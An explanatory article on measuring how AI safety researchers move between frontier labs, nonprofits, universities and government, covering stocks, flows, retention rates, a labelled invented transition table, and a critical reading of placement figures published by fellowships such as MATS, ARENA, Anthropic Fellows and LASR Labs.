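# Data on the career movements of AI safety researchers between labs, nonprofits and government

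## What career data can measure

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through faults, deliberate misuse or a loss of human control. Some researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, study the internal processes that produce a model's answers, or advise governments on rules. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, put it at roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE, a headcount in which part-time workers count as fractions). Its members work for AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes, and move between them.

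### Who works on AI safety, and for whom

No licence or professional register identifies AI safety researchers, so anyone counting them must first decide whom to include. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts AI safety research papers. Its *How we define AI safety tools* defines the field as research aimed at "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes work on bias and on making models explainable, but papers on public policy are less likely to qualify. The LessWrong post uses a different definition, and nearly half of its 1,100 FTE work on policy, governance or advocacy. An engineer who removes bias from a credit-scoring model is therefore doing safety research by ETO's definition but is probably missing from the FTE estimate, while roughly the reverse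 is true of a policy analyst. ETO's staff advise readers to treat their numbers as estimates, since informed people can reasonably disagree about what counts as AI safety research.

Employers are easier to classify than people. The frontier labs, which train the most capable general models, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, all of which have safety teams. Independent safety organisations belong to neither a frontier lab nor a government. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous behaviour, Redwood Research and FAR.AI do technical research, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) works on policy. Many are nonprofits, but Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, also counts because no frontier lab or government owns it. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT and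 smaller groups around a single professor. The main government employers are the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Even these categories can change for a single organisation. The tables of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, as a technical research body that closed in 2024 and again as an advocacy body founded in 2024. An employee who stayed there throughout would seem to have left technical research for advocacy.

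Funders have the clearest reason to follow careers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends heavily on projects that help new people enter the field, and *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites proposals for them. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of its staff, puts spending by the team that makes these grants at over $150 million in 2025. The same team surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023 about what had shaped their careers, partly to find out whether its grants had worked. A record of career moves can show where people ended up, but not what they would have done without the grant, which is what a funder would most like to know.

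Employers have other reasons to track researchers' career moves. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes labs competing for a small group of researchers whose work can determine how fast a lab improves its models, so each lab wants to know whom its rivals are hiring. An outside evaluator whose staff regularly go on to work for the companies whose models they tested has a retention problem and possibly an independence problem. Governments need people they have rarely employed before. The UK AI Security Institute says it was launched in 2023 because the centre of government needed technical expertise on AI, and its recruitment material mentions senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford among more than 100 technical staff. This is evidence that people move into government, but it doesn't show how long they stay.

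### Stocks, flows and rates

A **stock** is the number of people in a sector or organisation at one moment. Arrivals and departures link one stock to the next:

*stock at the end = stock at the start + arrivals − departures*

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, which explains how the US government measures turnover, uses the same relation, subtracting separations from hires to get the net change in employment. Headcounts at two dates give only this net change, not how many people joined or left. A sector that grows by 20 people may have gained 20 and lost nobody, or gained 70 and lost 50.

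**Gross flow** is the number of people who move from one sector to another in a period, and **net flow** is that number minus those who move the other way:

*net flow from A to B = (movers from A to B) − (movers from B to A)*

Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, 3 million unemployed people in the European Union found work and 2.5 million people in work became unemployed, a net flow of half a million people from unemployment into employment. The figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and were reported in *Millions find jobs as EU labour market shows quarterly churn* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

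Statisticians also express a flow as a share, and here the choice of denominator (the full group of which a percentage is a share) matters a great deal. Eurostat's *Labour market flow statistics in the EU* (2023) divides each flow by the number of people in the group they started from:

*share moving from A to B = (movers from A to B) ÷ (stock of A at the start)*

By that formula, the 3 million were 22.9% of the unemployed and the 2.5 million were 1.2% of those in work. The flows were of similar size, but the percentages differed because far more people were in work than unemployed. Comparing a small nonprofit sector with large companies raises the same problem. Ten people are 5% of a sector of 200 but 0.2% of a company of 5,000, so nonprofits can lose a much higher percentage of their staff even when equal numbers move in each direction.

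A **retention rate** is the share of a defined group still in place after a stated time:

*retention rate = (members of the group still there at the later date) ÷ (size of the group at the start)*

Retention can mean staying in the same organisation or in the same field, and the two rates can differ widely. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks staff through LinkedIn profiles, found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still at the company at the end of their second year. This figure measures retention in the organisation and doesn't cover where the other 20% went. Some may have continued safety research elsewhere.

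The **arrivals-to-departures ratio** is hires divided by leavers over the same period. In the second quarter of 2023 Google DeepMind hired about twelve research and advanced-engineering staff for every one who left; by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two, as Nolan reports from figures compiled by the British firm Zeki Data. It is tempting to read such a ratio as a measure of loyalty, but it mixes departures with growth. Some algebra makes this plain. If both rates are shares of the staff at the start of the period, then

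*arrivals ÷ departures = 1 + (growth rate ÷ leaving rate)*

Nolan reports annual growth in research and engineering headcount of 152% at Anthropic and 27% at DeepMind. Suppose 10% of staff left each company every year. Anthropic's ratio of hires to departures would then be about 16 to 1 and DeepMind's under 4 to 1, even though staff at the two were equally likely to leave. A high ratio is good evidence that an employer is expanding, but a retention rate is needed to show how long people stay.

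### The transition table

All of these measures could come from one dataset, if it exists, that records each person's sector at two dates. A table would show the sector at the first date in the rows and the sector at the second date in the columns. Eurostat builds such a table for people who are employed, unemployed or outside the labour force. A table for AI safety would need a row and a column for each kind of employer, and another row and column for everything outside the field, to count people who enter or leave it.

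The numbers below are invented. They describe an imaginary field over one year.

| Left ↓ / Joined → | Frontier lab (safety staff) | Independent safety organisation | University | Government | Outside the field | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab (safety staff) | 170 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Independent safety organisation | 24 | 150 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 200 |
| University | 14 | 16 | 106 | 4 | 10 | 150 |
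| Government | 4 | 5 | 1 | 38 | 2 | 50 |
| Outside the field | 48 | 43 | 25 | 8 | – | 124 |
| Column total | 260 | 220 | 140 | 60 | 44 | 724 |

People on the diagonal stayed in their sector. Each sector's row total is the number of people in it at the start of the year, and its column total is the number at the end. The bottom row of movers shows the 124 people who entered the field, and the "Outside the field" column shows the 44 who left it.

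Independent organisations, for example, lost 24 staff to frontier labs and got six back, a net loss of 18. They still grew from 200 to 220 people, because they had a net gain of 31 from outside the field and 10 from universities, and a net loss of only three to government. Someone with only the two headcounts would see 10% growth but not the net loss to the labs. The independent organisations had 70 arrivals and 50 departures, a ratio of 1.4, compared with 3 for the labs.

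The same row also gives retention rates. Of the 200 people who began the year at independent organisations, 150 (75%) were still in that sector at the end, and 188 (94%) were still in the field. Retention at individual organisations would be lower than either figure. If ten of the 150 had moved from METR to Apollo Research, they would still be counted on the diagonal, but only 70% of the 200 would have stayed with their original employer.

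Counting career moves requires a definition of a move. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compares the institutions each professor worked for in one year with those of the next, and records a move only when the two lists don't overlap. It excludes joint appointments. Under this rule, a researcher who kept a university post and added a part-time one at a lab would not count as having moved. Yearly snapshots also miss short stints, such as a job at a nonprofit that lasts from spring to autumn.

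Some people also drop out of the data. In the same study, a professor who leaves academia is no longer observed and does not count as a mover. Eurostat's surveys miss people in the second round who have moved house, refuse to answer or cannot be reached. Its statisticians have to assume that these people change jobs in the same way as those who remain, an assumption they call "relatively strong". It may be even stronger for AI safety, because someone who has left the field has less reason to answer a training programme's alumni survey than someone with a job in it to report.

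### Safety staff inside frontier labs

The invented table counts safety staff at frontier labs as part of the field, but people who compile real lists differ on whether to do so. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of research papers, includes Anthropic, DeepMind, Google Research and Meta among its sources for safety work, alongside nonprofits and the UK institute. *Coverage roster*, the source list of a dataset on job openings in AI safety, sorts employers into research, government and field-building and includes Anthropic only as a comparison. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* objected that it included Google DeepMind but not other companies with safety teams, and saw a case for including all of them or none. The author promised in response to add more labs.

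Measured retention depends heavily on whether lab safety staff count as part of the field. If they do, 94% of the 200 imaginary independent staff remained in the field after a year. If they don't, the 24 who went to labs count as exits, and retention falls to 82%. A looser rule would count anyone at a company with a safety team. If eight of the twelve people who left the field under the first rule had taken product or model-building jobs at the labs, the looser rule would raise retention to 98%. The 200 careers are the same in all three cases. The 94% figure suits someone asking whether trained people still do safety research, and the 82% figure suits someone worried about the supply of researchers who are independent of the labs. I can think of no question about safety work that the 98% figure answers correctly, though it is the easiest of the three to compute.

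Moves between employers are the easiest to track because employers are visible from outside and teams often are not. Zeki Data bases its counts on job titles such as research scientist and member of technical staff, which safety and non-safety researchers share. The LessWrong post estimates the size of labs' safety teams from their published research agendas and output, and acknowledges that many other employees may work on safety some of the time. Most public data doesn't record a move when a researcher transfers from a lab's safety team to its product side, though that researcher has in substance left the field.

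### PhDs, contracts and unpaid research

The other decision is what counts as a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people on a payroll, which excludes self-employed owners of unincorporated businesses, and it assigns contractors to the firm that formally employs them, wherever they work. By that standard, a researcher living on a personal grant has no employer, and a contractor who tests a lab's models through a staffing agency works for the agency. Short-term employees do count, so an institute that put twenty fellows on its payroll every summer would record twenty hires and twenty separations a year, even if no permanent employees joined or left.

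Many people in AI safety, especially early in their careers, work outside staff jobs at safety organisations. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term research programme meant to bring people into the field. It reports that 61% of participants were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Of all participants, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were taking PhDs, and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. A dataset that counted only staff jobs at such organisations would put the figure at 6% instead of 61%.

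The transition table counts PhD students under universities. If the 25 people who entered the imaginary field through universities were all new doctoral students, then not counting a PhD as a job would cut the year's entrants from 124 to 99. Independent researchers have no row because they belong to no organisation. A compiler must either add a category for them or place them outside the field, where they would look as if they had left it. Gaps between jobs can create the same false impression. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Job-to-Job Flows* (2022), which tabulates American workers by the job they left and the job they took, records a move only if the new job starts in the same quarter or the next one. A table built that way would omit a researcher who spends eight months on unpaid work between a fellowship and a staff post, although nothing about their career suggests they left the field.

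### Where the available evidence falls in the table

Training programmes publish placement figures for their own participants, which show entry to the field one cohort at a time. Alumni datasets built from public profiles cover entry for several programmes at once, and some later moves where the compiler has followed people past their first job. Estimates of the field's size give totals for each sector but not the moves between sectors. Commercial datasets on AI staff cover moves into and out of frontier labs, but they include technical staff of every kind, and much of what they record is movement from one lab to another. Surveys and interviews give scattered data on all types of move, along with people's reasons and intentions. Staff lists, filings and reported moves at independent organisations help to show movement into and out of that sector, which is mostly what measures of the direction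 of movement and length of stay depend on. Government staffing figures do the same for government, but they usually give only totals of people joining and leaving, without the sector they came from or went to.

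## Placement figures published by training programmes

Training programmes keep lists of their past participants and have good reason to track what they did next. Several publish a placement rate, the share of participants who hold a given kind of job at a stated time afterwards. These rates range from 12% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in whom the programmes counted, when they asked and what they accepted as a success, so nobody can rank the programmes by these figures.

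### The MATS alumni survey of 2024

The most detailed figures come from MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which places new researchers under experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. In early to mid-2024 its staff surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied.

Of the 72 people, 35 (49%) were "working/interning on AI alignment/control". Alignment research tries to give models the right goals, and control research looks for ways to use a model safely even if that fails. Another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities, which means making models more powerful. MATS combined the first two groups for its headline figure of 78%.

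The survey categories are broad. MATS published descriptions of what some alumni were doing, but didn't say which category each had chosen. These alumni included a first-year graduate student at Oxford, a doctoral student at Imperial College turning a MATS idea into a thesis, a co-founder of a for-profit safety company, and a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who thinks about alignment in spare time. About 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer, so at most 25 people reported accepting one. Some of the 35 people in the alignment and control category were therefore probably not in staff jobs but doing PhDs, attending other training programmes or running companies they had founded.

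MATS corrected its capabilities figure from 7%, or five people, to one person in 72. Two of the five were outside the group under study because they had not finished the programme before winter 2023–24. Two of the other three first answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. MATS still published the job descriptions of all three "for full transparency". One person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and longest stage of training a model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third worked with safety start-ups at the incubator Entrepreneur First, a job most people in the field would not call capabilities work.

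Counting the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS rejected that figure because several other alumni had also answered in or after September, so adding only these two would distort the result. That is a fair reason, but the full set of late replies would have been worth publishing, because survey researchers often use late respondents as a rough proxy for people who never respond.

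None of these percentages gives the share of alumni at frontier labs. When a reader asked whether the alignment category included safety jobs at labs, MATS replied that scholars on labs' safety teams had generally chosen it, and that some of them had also ticked capabilities. So the 49% includes people at frontier labs, independent organisations and universities. One respondent was about to pause a PhD and join Anthropic to study "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give dangerous traits so they can examine them. The survey would count this person as doing alignment work both before and after moving from a university to a frontier lab. MATS said the survey data were incomplete, so it was separately looking up where each alumnus had gone, mostly from public information.

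### What the missing replies could hide

If 72 people were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not reply. Of those who did, 56 were in one of the two categories that make up the 78%. Suppose that none of the 85 was doing alignment research. The true share would then be 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all 85 were doing it, the share would be 141 out of 157, or 90%. With *p* for the share among respondents and *r* for the response rate, the limits are:

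*lowest possible share = r × p*

*highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)*

If *r* is the survey's response rate, the lowest and highest possible placement rates differ by 1 − *r*, which here is 54 percentage points. A larger programme with the same response rate would have the same gap, so surveying more people doesn't narrow it unless a greater proportion of them reply.

Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the 85 non-respondents. If they were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment research, the overall share would be about 57%. For the share to reach 80%, 70 of the 85 would have to be doing it, a slightly higher rate than among respondents. That seems optimistic, because alumni who had found alignment work had good news to report, while those who had given up had less reason to fill in the form. But researchers with demanding lab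 jobs may also have ignored the survey, so non-response could also have lowered the reported share to some extent.

The same arithmetic matters more for small percentages. One capabilities worker among the 72 is consistent with a true share of anything from 0.6% to 55%. The top of that range is implausible, but if just ten of the 85 missing alumni had taken capabilities jobs, the share among all alumni would be 7%, the same as the figure MATS withdrew. The share in alignment and control, excluding independent researchers, could be anything from 22% to 76%.

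### The claim of 80%

In its call for applications due by 2 October 2025, MATS stated that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. This figure is hard to compare with the 78% because it covers people who finished by the end of 2024 instead of the summer of 2023, and it measures them at least nine months after graduation. "AI safety/security" is also a wider category than alignment, since it includes policy work and information security. MATS gave no response rate for the 80%. If the figure came from looking up each alumnus in public sources, it would be stronger evidence than the survey, because alumni can ignore a survey more easily than they can avoid being looked up.

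The next call, with a deadline of 18 January 2026, no longer limited the figure to people who graduated before 2025. MATS now put it at "about 80% of alumni", out of 446 fellows to date. The people newly included had left the programme only months earlier, so the rate could stay at 80% only if they had found safety work about as often as people who'd had years to do it. That could easily happen if MATS counted people in its own six-month extension as working in AI safety. Of the 98 researchers in the programme before the October call, 75 were continuing into the extension, so 77% of that cohort would have had a placement before any outside employer had hired them. Alternatively, someone may have dropped the qualifier when shortening the text. The older version, with the cut-off, is the better one to quote.

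In its October call, MATS also reported more than 200 alumni at "Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and more". Three of these are frontier labs, one is a government institute and four are independent research organisations. MATS gave no breakdown, so the figure is consistent with the programme mainly supplying the labs or mainly staffing nonprofits. With 446 fellows in total and 98 in the latest cohort, at most about 350 people can have graduated before 2025. The labs would employ about 14% of those 350 if a quarter of the 200 worked there, and about 43% if three-quarters did.

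### Results within months

The 61% placement rate for the spring 2024 MATS extension is based on 18 of its 36 scholars, whom MATS reached about five months after the extension ended. Each respondent therefore accounts for more than five percentage points. Depending on what the other 18 were doing, the true share of the 36 working full-time on AI safety was between 31% and 81%.

The 36 were also a selected group. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports 63 scholars in the main programme that preceded the extension. Fifty scholars applied for the extension, and MATS chose among them based on mentors' endorsements, research plans and whether they had secured independent funding. If anything, the follow-up should therefore show better results than a survey of the whole cohort would have.

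Three of the 18 scholars were unemployed, which MATS called a partial failure of its support for departing scholars. Another 22% were doing some safety-related work, so MATS also reported that only 17% were not working on AI safety. The placement rate is 61% if that 22% is excluded and 83% if it is included.

Most scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join a lab, in a technical job outside safety. Sixteen scholars answered a survey at the end of the extension. Most worried about their technical readiness, and some pointed to labs that asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Scholars from outside the United States brought up visas. Several respondents were doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job, so the low rate of movement into labs in 2024 was not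 evidence that people preferred independent work.

A single survey after five months also misses later moves, such as those of people who work independently for a year and then join a lab. Anthropic listed Sara Price, whom MATS quoted as one of the extension scholars, as a potential mentor for a fellowship with applications due by January 2026. She most likely either joined the company after the follow-up or was among the half who didn't reply, so the survey would have missed her move.

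ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches the machine-learning skills used in safety research, surveys participants on the last day. At the end of its sixth course, in October 2025, ARENA reported that four of 27 participants (15%) had confirmed offers of full-time work in technical AI safety starting within four months. The offers were to pursue "or to continue pursuing" such work, so some of the four may already have been in the field. Another 22 participants, and one of the four with offers, were applying for full-time roles or planning to. The figures were similar at the end of the fourth course, the previous year, when four of 33 participants (12%) had full-time AI safety roles and 24 were applying or planning to apply.

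These low rates do not show that ARENA does worse than MATS, because few people can finish a hiring process during a five-week course, and many who take one go on to a longer fellowship before they look for a job. Surveying participants on the last day, while everyone is still in the building, avoids the problem of non-response, and the job-seeking figures for the sixth course include all 27 participants. There is no second survey a year later to show how many of the 23 found the jobs they were looking for.

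### Offers and jobs at Anthropic

A frontier lab that runs its own fellowship can count its hires from its own records. Anthropic pays fellows to spend four months on safety research with mentors from its staff. In its call for applications due in January 2026, it stated that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. In a later call, for a cohort starting in January 2027, it stated that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.

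One figure counts job offers and the other counts jobs taken, which alone could explain the difference. If 42 of 100 fellows received offers and 36 accepted, both figures would be correct for the same people. But the group had also changed. Anthropic put the total at more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and the rate would also fall if later cohorts were larger and the company hired a smaller share of them. The publication figures dropped too. In the earlier call, over 80% of fellows had produced papers, and in the later one, over 65% had published work. Because both the definitions and the group changed, these figures can't establish whether Anthropic had become less likely to hire its fellows.

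The figure of 35% is nevertheless the clearest measure of movement into a frontier lab that any of these programmes offers, because it covers a single employer and a single kind of work. If 150 of the 200 fellows belonged to past cohorts, more than 50 people had joined Anthropic through the programme in less than two years. Anthropic also selects for this outcome by looking for applicants who are interested in a full-time role at the company. It says many other fellows went on to safety work at other organisations, but gives no number. The published rate also leaves out where fellows came from, so a fellow who left a nonprofit, joined Anthropic and stayed would count as a success for the programme even though the independent sector had lost a researcher.

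### LASR Labs and Astra

LASR Labs, a 13-week London programme in which teams of three or four write a research paper, reports the highest rate. In its call for the cohort starting in January 2027, it stated that 90% of alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security" and listed employers including the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Act office, Apollo Research, an OpenAI evaluation team and the funder Coefficient Giving. It gave the same 90% in an earlier call, written when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy. At least one more cohort may have finished between the two calls, so the unchanged rate could be a coincidence or an old figure that was never recalculated. Neither call gave the number of alumni, or a date or method for the figure.

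Alumni who "have gone on to work" in AI safety include anyone who has held a safety job at any time since the programme, even if they have since left. If 90 of 100 alumni find a safety job and 20 of those leave the field within two years, 90% have gone on to work in AI safety but only 70% still do. The first figure can't fall as people leave, so it doesn't show how long they stay.

Placement figures for the Astra Fellowship, a five-month programme at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, are worded in two ways. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of the first cohort "are now working full-time" in AI safety roles. A recruitment post, *Astra Fellowship*, reports that 80% of the same cohort "landed" full-time roles after the programme. Two people probably described one calculation in different words. If both statements were accurate, hardly anyone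 who found a job would have since left the field, which would be unusually good retention. Constellation lists employers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, and the British and American government institutes, but gives no breakdown. Fellowships designed to place people in government report on different outcomes.

### The figures side by side

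The table gives each figure with the group it describes. "Not stated" means that the programme published the percentage without that detail.

| Programme | Denominator | Result | When measured | Response rate | Sector split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey | 72 respondents from about 157 alumni of the first four programmes | 49% alignment or control; 29% independent research; 1.4% capabilities | Early to mid-2024, from under one year to about two years after the programme | 46% | Independent research only; other employers mixed |
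| MATS spring 2024 extension | 18 respondents from 36 scholars | 61% full-time on AI safety; 22% some safety work; 17% unemployed | About five months after | 50% | 33% independent research, 22% PhDs, 6% technical safety organisations |
| MATS, October 2025 call | Alumni who graduated before 2025; number not stated | 80% working on AI safety or security | At least nine months after | Not stated | "200+" at labs, government and nonprofits together |
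| MATS, January 2026 call | Alumni with no cut-off date; 446 fellows in total | About 80% working in AI safety or security | Any time after | Not stated | None |
| ARENA 4.0 | 33 participants | 12% with a full-time safety role | Last day, October 2024 | Not stated | None |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 participants | 15% with a confirmed full-time offer | Last day, October 2025 | All 27 | None |
| Anthropic Fellows, January 2026 call | Previous cohorts; number not stated | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Not stated | Not stated | One frontier lab |
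| Anthropic Fellows, later call | Past cohorts, from a total of over 200 fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | One frontier lab |
| LASR Labs | Alumni of previous cohorts; number not stated | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Any time after | Not stated | None |
| Constellation, Astra | First cohort; number not stated | Over 80% now in full-time safety roles | Not stated | Not stated | None |

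The rows with the highest rates have the least detail. Programmes published those rates in advertisements to attract applicants, while the lower rates come from reports written to find out what had gone wrong. A programme with excellent results might also advertise them briefly, so the 90% for LASR Labs may be right, but outsiders cannot check it. Even for the only two rows with both a response rate and a follow-up after the programme, the true rate could lie anywhere within a range of 50 percentage points or more.

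Only the MATS extension and Anthropic's fellowship give usable figures on the direction of movement, and the figures conflict. Few of the MATS scholars reached a frontier lab within five months, while more than a third of Anthropic's fellows joined one. The programmes ran in different years, and Anthropic's exists partly to recruit for Anthropic. Where newcomers go seems to depend heavily on who trains them. To calculate a net flow from these rates, a compiler would have to weight each by the size of its programme and then subtract the people who move the other way, whom no programme counts.

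### What participants think the programmes changed

The usual way to learn what participants would have done without a programme is to ask them. MATS did this in the 2024 survey, mostly about publications, and reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of the 72 respondents, about 49 people, had published any alignment research, so the 78% can't refer to all 72. If the figure is a share of those 49, it represents about 38 people, or just over half of respondents.

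"Possibly" is also a weak answer, since someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that a paper would never have appeared without MATS could tick it honestly. MATS combined these answers with the "probably" ones. Some answers are hard to interpret. For one alumnus who had organised two conferences, the recorded answers were that the events would probably not have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months.

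Only 8% of respondents said MATS had not helped them progress through hiring rounds. It had improved the research or technical skills of 49%, and had given 38% credentials that employers could recognise. These answers are more convincing than the ones about publications, because respondents had to report what MATS contributed rather than guess what would have happened without it. But helping fellows get hired may not add anyone to the field. If a well-known fellowship helps one good applicant get a job ahead of another, that applicant benefits but the number of researchers stays the same.

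MATS also asked whether the programme had done any harm, and it published several critical replies. One alumnus thought they would have learned more engineering in their former job as a machine-learning engineer. Another had gone into technical research because of MATS and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. A third had felt out of place among AI safety researchers and became less involved afterwards. MATS did not say how many people gave answers like these, so it is unclear how common such cases are.

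ARENA asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. In 2025 the average answer was 10.8 weeks, for content that the course covers in four. Taken at face value, the course saved participants about seven weeks on average, which is useful but a much smaller effect than a career change. Participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.7 to 8.4 out of 10, so they were evidently already fairly sure when they arrived.

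Most people on these programmes were already committed to AI safety, which makes it hard to credit their placement rates to the training. ARENA chose 31 people from about 280 applicants in 2025, and one of its two main criteria was how likely they were to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. One of the 31 turned the place down for a job elsewhere. Among the MATS alumni who replied in 2024, 30% would have taken part without any stipend. People this committed might well have found safety work without the programmes, if perhaps later. Comparing the careers of applicants who only just missed a place with those of participants who only just got one would help test this, but neither MATS nor ARENA did so in these reports.

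Founders of organisations make the strongest claims of a counterfactual effect. One respondent to the MATS survey wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founder of the research organisation Timaeus was more cautious, and thought that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. Founders are not neutral judges, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is both a MATS alumnus and a MATS mentor. Still, MATS reported in October 2025 that 10% of its pre-2025 graduates had co-founded safety or security start-ups that were still active. A placement rate counts each founder once and leaves out the jobs their organisations create, such as those at Apollo, which has since hired people from both MATS and LASR Labs.

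## Alumni datasets built from public profiles

Many people who work on AI safety list their job history on LinkedIn or a personal page, so a researcher can trace a programme's alumni without contacting them. This avoids the low response rates of alumni surveys, but the profiles can be incomplete or out of date because people decide what to include and when to update it.

### How the method works

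The compiler lists the alumni, finds a public page for each one, assigns each person's current job to a category, and then compares it with what that person was doing at an earlier date. With a category for everyone at both dates, the compiler could fill in a transition table for those alumni.

A programme can build its alumni list from its own records, which include everyone it admitted. An outsider usually has to search LinkedIn for people who mention the programme, so the list leaves out anyone who doesn't. Alumni with no public trace stay on the programme's list and normally count as not working in the field, which lowers the measured share of alumni who work in it. The outsider's list omits them entirely. If alumni who leave the field tend to drop the programme from their profiles, the outsider's figure will be too high.

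Jobs are hard to categorize because titles at frontier labs often don't separate safety researchers from other staff, and a civil servant may spend one day a week on AI. Profiles can also be out of date. Someone who left a safety nonprofit in March and hasn't edited their page by June still appears to work there, which makes people seem to stay longer than they do. New hires who haven't yet announced a job don't appear at their new employer.

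The earlier date can come from the same page, since most profiles list jobs with dates, or from something the person wrote at the time, such as an application form. An application form is better evidence, because people edit their job history on profiles and often leave out short jobs.

### Nine fellowships in one dataset

Christopher Clay's LessWrong post *Where do AI safety fellows go* describes a dataset of 647 profiles that he compiled during a summer research project, most likely in 2025. It covers people who had attended, or were then attending, one of nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning programmes Clay thought could lead straight into a job. Most of the fellowships focus on research, but Talos, a policy fellowship, and Tarbell, which trains journalists, put more weight on placing people in jobs.

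Clay counted how many people had done another AI safety fellowship before or after the one that put them in the dataset.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
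| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

In total, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so about 13 must have done one before and another after. The nine rows add up to 665, presumably because some people appear in two.

The contrast between ERA and MATS is the clearest pattern. At ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, 20.2% of fellows went on to another programme and 9.5% had come from one. At MATS, 6.9% went on to another programme and 15.1% had come from one. Clay concluded that ERA is a feeder for other fellowships and that MATS comes near the end of the route. The 13.3-point gap in later fellowships is too wide to attribute to chance, because random variation in groups of this size would seldom produce a difference of more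 than eight or nine points. The 5.6-point gap in earlier fellowships could easily be chance.

Both sets of figures are probably too low. Current participants have had no time to do another fellowship, which lowers the figures most for fast-growing programmes. MATS had 98 researchers in a single 2025 cohort, so much of its low onward rate may reflect how recently its fellows finished. Clay also warned that people are less likely to list on LinkedIn the less competitive programmes, which they tend to do first.

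Clay found it inefficient that one fellow in nine went on to a further fellowship, since none of the nine programmes is designed to be much more senior than the others. A commenter on the post, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, thought this no worse than a student doing several internships. Some people may also need six months of funding and mentoring to change career, while others need three. The overlap means that adding up the programmes' own placement totals would count some careers twice. For example, a researcher who goes from ERA to MATS and then to a staff job at METR is a success for both programmes. By Clay's figures, this could happen with about one fellow in five.

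Clay also counted moves between pairs of programmes, and one count conflicts with his table. He found nine people who had gone directly between GovAI and IAPS, a policy institute, but the table has only four IAPS alumni who did any other fellowship. He may have listed people who did both under GovAI alone. An error of that size would barely change the overall percentages, but it would make the smallest rows unusable. Outsiders can't easily check, because the dataset contains personal information and Clay grants access individually.

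### Are 80% of fellows still in the field?

Clay also made quick estimates from the profiles that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety and that most of those were at nonprofits. He extracted the data with AI tools and judged by eye who counted. He asked readers to treat the results as a rough guide, and told one who asked that he had no formal definition of AI safety work.

How much this matters depends on two kinds of mistake, missing people who do safety work and counting people who don't:

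*reported share = true share × (proportion of safety workers recognised) + (1 − true share) × (proportion of others counted by mistake)*

If Clay recognised every safety worker but also wrongly counted three in ten of the other alumni, perhaps because their employers sounded relevant, a reported 80% would mean a true share of 71%. If Clay made no false inclusions but missed one safety worker in ten, the true share would be 89%. Errors of judgement alone probably moved the figure up or down by about ten points. The nine programmes include many borderline cases, such as a Tarbell alumnus who reports on AI companies for a newspaper.

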